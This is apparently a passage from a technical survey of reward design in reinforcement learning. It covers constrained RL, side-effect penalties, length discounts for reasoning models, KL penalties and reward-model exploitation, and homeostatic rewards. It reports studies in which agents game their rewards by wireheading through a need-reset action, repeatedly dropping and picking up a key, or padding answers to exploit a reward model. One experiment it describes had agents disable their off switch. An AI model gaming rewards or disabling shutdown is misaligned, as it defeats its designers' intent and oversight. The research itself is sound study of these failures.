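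λ = (c − d)/ρ, between 0 and the highest allowed value

The drawback is that the penalty weight stays at 0 until the cost exceeds the limit. If it takes a weight of 0.3 to restrain the agent and ρ is 50, the cost will settle 15 above the limit.

A limit on the average also permits very bad attempts. Nine attempts with no cost and one with a cost of 250 average 25, which meets a limit of 25. *Saute RL* (2022) proposes a method that adds information to the agent's state so that nearly every attempt stays within the limit. The paper reports these results from training a simulated car:

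| Method | Task return | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Usual multiplier | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two multipliers barely reduced the cost of the worst attempts. Sauté almost eliminated the cost but reduced the return by about 5 percent. Even after considerable tuning, the researchers found no significant difference between the two multipliers, so the advantage that Stooke and colleagues reported may depend on the task.

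Multipliers can also make an agent too cautious. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, methods with multipliers were generally the safest but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Some newer methods use a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can spread the large multipliers near a hazard to safe states next to it, and proposes a more stable way to train it.

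### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A cost critic can only predict costs that a designer has defined, and no designer can list everything an agent might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore study a general penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the new state and a baseline state)

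The baseline represents how things would or should have been without the agent's interference. The weight β should be large enough to make the agent walk around a vase but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Their measure of difference, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Suppose there are ten possible states. Pushing a box into a corner makes four of them unreachable, a difference of 0.4, while pushing it to the side makes one unreachable, a difference of 0.1. A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. If it can't after either push, both get the maximum difference of 1. In the experiments, agents with the simpler measure took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

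*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) extends this idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. The designer chooses n auxiliary reward functions, and a critic Qᵢ learns how much of each reward the agent could earn. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty = (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

With one auxiliary reward, an action that lowers the reward's attainable value from 0.8 to 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.5λ. An action that raises the value from 0.8 to 1 also incurs a penalty of 0.2λ.

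*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on SafeLife, a game where patterns of living cells grow, die or stay stable. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but not for leaving green cells alone. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells left at the end with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

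The auxiliary reward had nothing to do with green cells. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. A critic then learned its attainable value for a million steps before the agent began training with the penalty. The results, compared with PPO without a penalty, were:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
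|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easier levels | 28% of PPO's | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% of PPO's | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% of PPO's | Lower |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% of PPO's | 111% of PPO's |

Surprisingly, even such an arbitrary goal protected the green cells. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so a single goal is enough to detect much of the damage. The size of the effect is less certain. In separate runs on the easier levels, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98 percent of its reward. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

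With a higher maximum λ of 0.5, the agents became more cautious, and at still higher values they stopped moving. Doing nothing never incurs an AUP penalty, so it becomes the best policy once the penalties for acting exceed the reward. One remedy is to put the task first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes how Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues set a fixed limit on lost task performance and reduce side effects only within that limit.

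That remedy doesn't help when the penalty can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes environments where even a small movement eventually changes almost everything. A large penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a small one may let it cause serious damage.

### How the choice of baseline changes behaviour

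Krakovna and colleagues show that a poor baseline can cause harm that an agent without a penalty would usually avoid. In one small environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent has to walk to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would change the world irreversibly. An agent without a penalty usually left the sushi alone.

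Using the state that would exist if the agent had never acted avoids this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes a different problem in an environment where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without a penalty, agents almost always left the vase safe.

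A *stepwise* baseline solves both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards.

The stepwise baseline also has weaknesses. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues propose a better default, such as following the road, but this is hard to define for every task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly measures harm against a chosen reference action or a baseline policy's action.

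Lindner and colleagues add that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and wind through the open door would knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. No existing baseline both encouraged useful corrections such as closing the door and discouraged the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

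An agent's behaviour also depends on whether the penalty covers all changes or only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes, which leaves the agent free to make improvements. But Krakovna and colleagues ran a test that compared the agent with one that had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalised for every change usually left it alone, because disabling it increased what they could achieve and so was penalised.

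Even with a good baseline, these penalties measure losses to the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this criticism of AUP and of a related method that rewards the ability to perform future tasks. An agent can therefore harm a person without penalty if it can still do everything it could do before.

### Shorter answers without lower accuracy

Training a language model to reason can make its answers longer, so they take more compute to generate. A simple length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Because it penalizes correct and wrong answers alike, it can discourage work on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem after 1,000 tokens. An attempt then earns 0.05 on average but loses 0.1 to the penalty, so the model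 does best by giving up immediately.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, instead discount the reward for a correct answer:

reward = γᴷ × correctness + format reward

K is the number of reasoning tokens, and correctness is 1 or 0. A wrong answer gets no correctness reward at any length, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. The paper treats a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, but the example above shows that the two can favour different behaviour on hard problems.

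Discounting can still favour a short answer that is less likely to be right. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time with 500 tokens and 70 percent with 200. With γ = 0.999, the long answer is worth 0.55 on average and the short one 0.57. With γ = 0.9999, the values are 0.86 and 0.69, so the long answer is worth more.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, a discount factor γ below 1 but close enough to it puts accuracy first and, among the most accurate policies, favours the one with the shortest correct answers. How close γ must be depends on the model and the problems. The theorem doesn't limit the length of wrong answers. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues lower γ until accuracy on the training problems begins to fall.

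They trained several models with GRPO, with and without the discount. The results for the two smaller models were:

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
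| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Two larger models, each tested on four sets of harder problems, gave answers that were 14 to 43 percent shorter. Their accuracy changed by −1.2 to +10 percentage points. The larger gains are less certain because the figures average several evaluations of each model rather than several training runs.

With a stronger discount, answers to GSM8K problems kept getting shorter but became less accurate. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 0.5 to 1 point when Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount to the whole response instead of only the reasoning. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers.

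### Staying close to a reference policy

Ayoub and colleagues also found that a policy that changes too fast under a discount can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent this, they subtract a divergence penalty, which is common in language-model training. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. A reward model's scores are likely to be most reliable for responses like those it was trained on, so staying close to the reference should limit the damage from scoring errors.

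Ayoub and colleagues periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. In the earlier majority-vote example, a fixed reference would hold the probability of the majority answer at 0.82, while a reference that moves after each round lets it keep rising towards 1.

A penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy can fail too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward that equals true quality plus an error, including the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to 0.

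Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a response with an error above 1,000. A new policy raises this chance to 1 percent and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², a policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 10, with a divergence of just 0.00015. True quality barely changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. A larger β can't prevent this, because even larger and rarer errors can give the same gain with as little divergence as necessary.

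With a light-tailed error, the same strategy requires a large divergence. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1 percent would require a divergence of about 9.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true quality without limit.

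To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference policy. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of responses would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and require a divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

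Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the harmful policy. It reinforces only responses that the model produces, and a response with a one-in-a-million chance will rarely appear in a run that samples only tens of thousands. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out this kind of failure. A checker that scores each response 0 or 1 gives a bounded reward. The bound has to apply to each response, because a few extreme scores could still dominate a bounded average.

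Changing what the penalty measures is less promising. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state, because comparing action probabilities can miss important changes in behaviour. Kwa and colleagues reply that the heavy-tail problem remains if the new penalty also uses KL divergence.

Light tails alone don't make a divergence penalty safe either, because the positive result also requires the error to be independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. For example, a reward model might overrate padded answers, which are worse for the reader. A policy could then raise its score by adding a little padding to every answer, without any extreme errors.

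## Drives and pain-like signals that an agent can relieve or switch off

If one of an agent's actions directly changes an internal signal used as reward, the agent can collect reward that way instead of doing the task, which is called *wireheading*. Similarly, eating relieves an animal's hunger and keeps it alive, but a drug that only removed the feeling would let it starve. Wireheading differs from padding answers to exploit a reward model's mistakes, because padding leaves the reward model unchanged.

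### Reward for relieving a need

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) bases reward on *homeostasis*, the way a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to an ideal level. The *drive* measures how far the body is from those levels, and the reward for an event is how much it reduces the drive. Food is therefore worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, and eating too much gives a negative reward.

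In a simple version, each need h is a number between 0 (satisfied) and 1. Needs grow a little at every step until some event relieves them. The drive D and the reward are:

D = h₁² + h₂² + …

reward = D before the step − D after the step

Squaring makes urgent needs count for more. Lowering a need from 0.8 to 0.6 earns a reward of 0.28, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 earns 0.08.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the discount factor γ is below 1, the policy that maximizes this reward also minimizes the discounted sum of the drive over time. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an animal that nearly starved and then ate its fill would earn as much as one that ate regularly.

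Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much relief a meal will bring, because an animal can't wait for digestion to find out. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. It would also explain why, in one experiment, thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. Reward and actual relief can therefore occur separately. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same kind of reward to eating behaviour over longer periods.

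### Why relief can never earn more than a fixed amount

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, asks whether an agent will still exploit a homeostatic reward when there is a limit on how much it can earn. The agents have three needs that each start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Let D₀ be this starting drive and Dₜ the drive after t steps. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

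(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

With discounting, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The drive is never negative, so both formulas only subtract from D₀, and no attempt can receive a reward above 0.75. Relieving the same need repeatedly can't raise the reward past this limit, because the need has to grow again first, and that growth reduces the reward by at least as much as the next relief adds.

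This reward resembles potential-based shaping with the potential Φ = −D, but it leaves out the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the omission adds a penalty of 1 percent of the drive at every step, which favours policies that relieve needs early. The final potential may also differ from 0, because needs can still be high when an episode ends. Without discounting, an agent that starts with a drive of 0.75 receives a total reward of 0.25 if it ends with a drive of 0.5, and 0.75 if it ends with no drive. The shaping theorem therefore can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

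### Agents that could reset their needs

Metoyer trained agents on two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and faster solutions earn more. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area of the grid and the current level of its needs.

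The needs are to explore, to grasp and to open. Each view that is new in the current attempt lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removes the need to open. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door relieve these last two needs.

The learner was PPO, trained for two million steps on each of 20 *seeds*, or random starting conditions. A seed counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts at the end of training. Some runs *normalised* the advantages, rescaling them so that every small batch had the same average and spread.

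Metoyer then gave the agents an action that sets all three needs to 0. Using it on the first step immediately earns the full 0.75. In the comparison runs, the same action did nothing. The numbers of solved seeds were:

| Task, growth of each need per step | Advantages normalised | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
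| DoorKey, 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 seeds, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

In the first of these settings, agents trained on the external reward alone solved the task on 11 of 20 seeds. The homeostatic reward raised this to 20 when agents had to earn their relief, but lowered it to 1 when they could reset their needs. Without normalisation, agents trained on the external reward alone didn't solve DoorKey on any seed, so results from that setting can't show whether a resettable signal is worse than none.

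Charging the agent for each reset restored learning:

| Cost per reset | Seeds solved | Average success over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 90% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough for every seed to solve the task by the end, although learning was slower than without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 seeds would solve it at this penalty.

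### Why the agents failed although solving paid more

An attempt that doesn't solve the task earns no external reward, so the cap limits its total to 0.75. If any solution earns more than that, the best policy must solve the task. For 200 layouts of each task, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution and calculated what it and some variations would earn. At the growth rates used in the reset experiments, the best solution found for each layout earned at least 1.46 and used the reset once or twice before reaching the goal. The best policy therefore does some wireheading but also solves the task.

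This calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, and Metoyer doesn't work out the best policy for an agent with a limited view. But in comparison runs with the slower growth rate and normalised advantages, agents with a limited view and no reset solved DoorKey in about 20 steps, which earns about 0.80 in external reward alone after discounting. Agents with the reset could have followed the same policy by never using it. This is strong evidence that they failed because of how they learned, not because the combined reward favoured giving up.

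The failed DoorKey agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Their policies remained close to random, with an action entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for choosing equally among all seven actions. They used the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps at the slower growth rate, less than the 14 percent expected by chance, and on 19 to 27 percent at the faster rate, so they had not simply learned to use it as often as possible. At both rates their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the cap.

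Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour already earns most of the available relief. A calculation supports this for the slower growth rate. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random would reset its needs every seven steps on average and earn about 0.69. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.71, almost no better than chance. At the faster rate, random resets would earn about 0.55 and the trained agents earned 0.70 to 0.72, so they had learned to time the resets better.

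The same calculation suggests why the size of the reset penalty matters so much. At 0.01 per reset, the discounted penalties for random resets total about 0.14, which leaves most of the relief. At 0.1 per reset, they total about 1.43, twice the relief.

A free reset also removes the guidance that made the homeostatic reward useful. Picking up the key at the start of an attempt earns about 0.25, because the need to grasp is at 0.5. Seven steps after a reset, that need has grown to only 0.04, and picking up the key earns 0.002. Losing this guidance can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that lost nothing else should do about as well as one trained on the external reward alone, which solved 11 of 20 seeds in DoorKey and all 20 in KeyCorridor. The rewards from resetting must also have interfered with learning from the goal.

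Nearly all the DoorKey agents with a reset reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Metoyer expected at least a fifth of the agents that later failed to have partly learned the task before losing it, but only 7 of 77 had. Most had reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it.

### Dropping and picking up the key again

In DoorKey, agents without a reset sometimes farmed the reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again when needs grew quickly and advantages were normalised. These agents farmed in no seeds at a growth rate of 1/160, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. The nine seeds with farming at 1/40 were the same nine that failed.

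Farming was a bad policy even by the agent's own reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, farming kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. If both reach 1, the drive is at least 2, so the total undiscounted relief can't exceed 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The farming agents received between −1.54 and −1.27.

Metoyer proposed that agents settle into farming before they find the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the room with the goal early in training, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. Farming disappeared when advantages weren't normalised, except in agents given a fixed, uncapped bonus for every event. Those agents still farmed on all 20 seeds, picking up the key about 297 times per attempt. Metoyer advises against turning normalisation off, because agents trained on the external reward alone needed it to learn DoorKey.

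In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all stopped. Every seed without a reset solved the task.

### How far these results can be trusted

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and reports all of them, grouped into 23 hypotheses. Nine were not supported, including the predictions about the penalty of 0.1, the lost skill and the early start of farming, as well as a formula for when agents would farm and the expectation that farming would also persist in KeyCorridor. For the last three rounds, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each file of predictions. Readers can check that the files match the fingerprints, but must rely on Metoyer's account of when the files were written.

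Metoyer's hypothesis that growing needs would make agents learn faster by adding urgency failed. Agents whose needs never grew first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 when needs grew at 1/160. The benefit of the homeostatic reward therefore seems to have come from giving agents credit for useful steps that Metoyer had chosen in advance, such as picking up the key. With only the need to explore, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds at one growth rate and in none at another, while agents with a simple novelty bonus solved it in 17.

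The study is a preprint without peer review, and it covers one learning algorithm on two small tasks. Metoyer never varied the small bonus for random action choices in PPO's settings. Since the failed policies were nearly random, a different bonus might have changed the result. The software also missed some relief events, including all door events during each environment's first attempt. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer's follow-up with other drives, corrected this fault and published its predictions before the experiments. A free reset still reduced the number of solved DoorKey seeds from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

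### Why pain may need to be hard to ignore

Metoyer's agents did better when relief was hard to get or had to be earned. The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related argument about pain in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. People can usually ignore hunger for a while, but strong pain is harder to ignore. Branwen asks why the body doesn't send a neutral warning that a person can consider and then ignore.

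For Branwen, pain matters because people have to weigh it as a drawback when they make decisions. Calling pain a negative reward doesn't explain this, because if an agent always acts for the same number of steps, adding 10 to every reward can make all the rewards positive without changing which behaviour is best.

Branwen's explanation is that people act on plans, and plans can be wrong. He discusses Morsella's thought experiment about a nervous system in which running across burning sand to reach water would feel good, because it is the right thing to do. But the sand may be hotter than expected, or there may be no water. If the plan determined how running felt, the runner would get no signal that the plan was failing. Pain provides that signal because it comes from the burns, whatever the runner expected.

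A critic has a similar weakness when it learns from its own later estimates, because only measured rewards can correct them. In Branwen's account, pain provides these measurements continuously. It leaves every action possible, since people accept injections and have even cut off a trapped hand to survive. But the pain lasts as long as the damage does, and if the expected benefit never comes, the person eventually abandons the plan.

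### Patients who switched off an artificial warning

The closest test of this argument comes from Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy in India. According to Christianity Today, he concluded that most of the disease's visible damage, such as missing fingers and open ulcers, results from a loss of sensation, because patients injured themselves without noticing. The Los Angeles Times (1996) describes a five-year project, funded by the US government, in which Brand tried to build a substitute for pain. Sensors in gloves and socks were meant to warn people with nerve damage from leprosy or diabetes.

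Branwen, citing Brand and Yancey's *The gift nobody wants* (1993), recounts that patients ignored the device's warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm lay in the future. After the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

These patients understood well enough what the device was for, and they still overrode it. This supports Branwen's claim that a warning isn't enough if a person can dismiss it without consequence. But Branwen doesn't say how many patients there were or compare the device with one they couldn't switch off, so the story doesn't show how much injury such a device would have prevented. Unlike Metoyer's agents, which collected a reward and never finished the task, the patients switched off a penalty in order to finish what they were doing.

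### People who feel little or no pain

People born unable to feel pain often suffer serious injuries without noticing, and Branwen argues that these injuries and the poor planning that goes with them are eventually fatal. This shows that pain is useful, but not that it has to be hard to ignore, because these people feel none.

Cases of partial insensitivity to pain are more informative. Because of a mutation, members of the Marsili family feel pain only briefly. They break bones and accumulate scars, but avoid the worst injuries seen in people who feel no pain. We would expect this if pain protects people partly by persisting. However, the mutation impairs their pain perception in general, so they may also fail to notice some injuries.

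People with *pain asymbolia* recognise pain but don't find it unpleasant, and Branwen reports that they maim and kill themselves. Of his examples, this one most strongly supports the view that information about damage isn't enough by itself.

Branwen argues that pain must hurt to do its job, but other examples in his classification fit this claim less well. Some patients given morphine after pain has begun, and some who have had a lobotomy, say the pain is as intense as before but no longer bothers them. Branwen lists these experiences as useful, but he doesn't explain what makes them useful or say whether they still protect the patients from injury. If they do, pain doesn't always have to hurt to be effective.

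Branwen also lists the rush of adrenaline in combat or an accident, when people may not feel their injuries. Not feeling pain can help then, because stopping to protect a wound could be more dangerous than continuing. This fits the main argument, since the person doesn't decide to switch the pain off. But it means that the best protection is a signal that only a fairly reliable mechanism can suppress, rather than one that can't be suppressed at all.

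Chronic pain is a more serious difficulty, because it can continue when there is no injury to prevent. If people can't dismiss a signal, they are stuck with it even when it is wrong. Suppose that obeying a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true one does 10. Obeying is then better if the alarm has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Pain from a burning hand easily meets this condition, but pain that has long outlasted its cause may not, and it harms the sufferer every day. Branwen acknowledges that pain often backfires in this way. His argument therefore supports making a signal hard to override only when it is more reliable than the agent's own judgment about when to ignore it.

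A signal can also be a poor guide to the task even when the agent can't tamper with it. The DoorKey agents that kept dropping and picking up the key, for example, had no way to reset their needs.

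## Choosing the internal reward by its results

A designer who can't predict how an internal reward will affect learning can try several and keep the one whose agents earn the most external reward. At the inner level, each agent learns from its internal reward, which gives frequent feedback but may be a poor guide to the task, while at the outer level a slower process compares the external results and changes the internal reward. In the corridor, a designer could train some agents with a bonus of 0.1 for entering B and others with a bonus of 0.2. If the second group shuttles between A and B, it earns no external reward, and the designer can drop the 0.2 bonus without working out why it failed.

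The outer process is slow because a whole training run yields only one result. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen compares learning only from these results to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Years of decisions, perhaps billions of them, produce a single bit of information. In a two-level scheme, the outer process only has to use that information to correct the few numbers that define the internal reward, which guides the individual decisions.

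### Why the best reward for learning can differ from the goal

Most theory of reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, look for its source in evolution. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best internal reward for a particular agent A. Let R be the set of rewards under consideration and P a distribution of environments. When the agent learns from reward r in environment e, it produces a lifetime record h. The external result of that lifetime is its fitness, F(h). The optimal reward is

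r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h), for e drawn from P and h from A learning with r in e

The set of rewards R includes fitness itself, so on average the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness. It can do better only if an agent trained directly on fitness falls short of the highest possible fitness. Real agents often fall short because they have limited lifetimes, explore imperfectly and discount later rewards. A different reward can make up for some of these limits.

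Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 cells with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food, but the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. They compared 54,000 rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its position.

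In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward found for this version was 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, −0.01 when a hungry agent had just opened one box while the other was open or closed, and −0.05 in every other hungry state. While the boxes were empty, opening one therefore brought the smallest penalty, so the agents practised finding and opening boxes before food appeared. Over their lifetimes they ate more than agents with the best reward that depended only on eating. They also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, whereas the other agents mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

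Some of the 54,000 rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating. This is a form of farming, and the outer search rejected these rewards because fitness counted meals, not open boxes.

The best reward also included a small penalty for hunger, and it did far better than any reward that was positive for meals and 0 otherwise. The researchers think the penalty helps because it makes the agent's initial value estimates optimistic by comparison, which encourages it to try new actions.

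The positions of the boxes differed between environments, so each agent had to learn them. Once food appeared, opening a box gave access to it in every environment, so the reward could encode that rule from the start. Singh and colleagues believe evolution built a reward for exploration into animals in a similar way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. If exploration were rewarding only because it had led to food in the past, its appeal should fade when no food follows, as happens with other learned rewards. Experiments show that it doesn't, and children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to connect exploring with food.

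### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated evolution choose the internal reward. Each agent inherited two networks. The action network chose its moves and changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network scored the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The reward at each step was the change in this score:

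reward = score of the present situation − score of the previous one

The change in the evaluation network's output from one step to the next is the temporal-difference error of a critic that never learns, with no external reward and γ = 1. The agent's survival and reproduction determined which evaluation networks passed to the next generation. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has some innate evaluation of this kind, and that the evaluation must evolve along with the behaviours it applies to.

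Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original study gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. They rebuilt its world, in which agents look for plants and avoid carnivores, and ran 4,000 trials of each strategy. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The average survival times, in steps, were:

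| Strategy | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best with both kinds of agent, as in the original finding. Adding learning to evolution extended survival by about 240 to 260 steps, but adding evolution to learning extended it by only 61 steps with neural networks and 128 with rule lists. Neural agents with evolution alone died out sooner than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. A limit of 2,000 steps may be too short to show what evolution can do, because a longer trial would allow more generations.

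It is also too short to show whether a good evaluation network lasts. Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out. They name *shielding* as one factor, where one inherited trait makes up for a defect in another and so hides the defect from natural selection.

An evaluation network could decay if agents inherit action networks that already avoid carnivores. A mutation that makes the evaluation network score carnivores highly then does little harm at first, because the agents rarely get close enough for the wrong scores to affect their learning. The mutation can therefore spread through the population. If a later mutation weakens the inherited avoidance, learning will push the agents towards carnivores instead of restoring the avoidance. Selection acts on the whole agent, so good survival doesn't prove that the internal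 reward is sound.

### Following the gradient through an update

Evolution tries random changes to the reward. If how the reward enters the learning rule is known, an outer process can instead calculate which change would help. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh did this in 2018, using gradient ascent on the external return to adjust the parameters of an intrinsic reward.

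The chain rule shows how such a gradient works. Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the parameters of the intrinsic reward. A simple policy-gradient update with learning rate α is

θ′ = θ + α Σ Gₜ(η) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ(η) is the return from step t, including the intrinsic reward. The recorded states and actions are fixed, so η affects the update only through Gₜ:

∂θ′/∂η = α Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × ∂Gₜ/∂η

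Let J(θ′) be the expected external return of the updated policy. Its gradient with respect to η is

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The second factor measures how the reward changed the policy, and the first measures whether that change raised the external return. The outer process then moves η in the direction that raises J.

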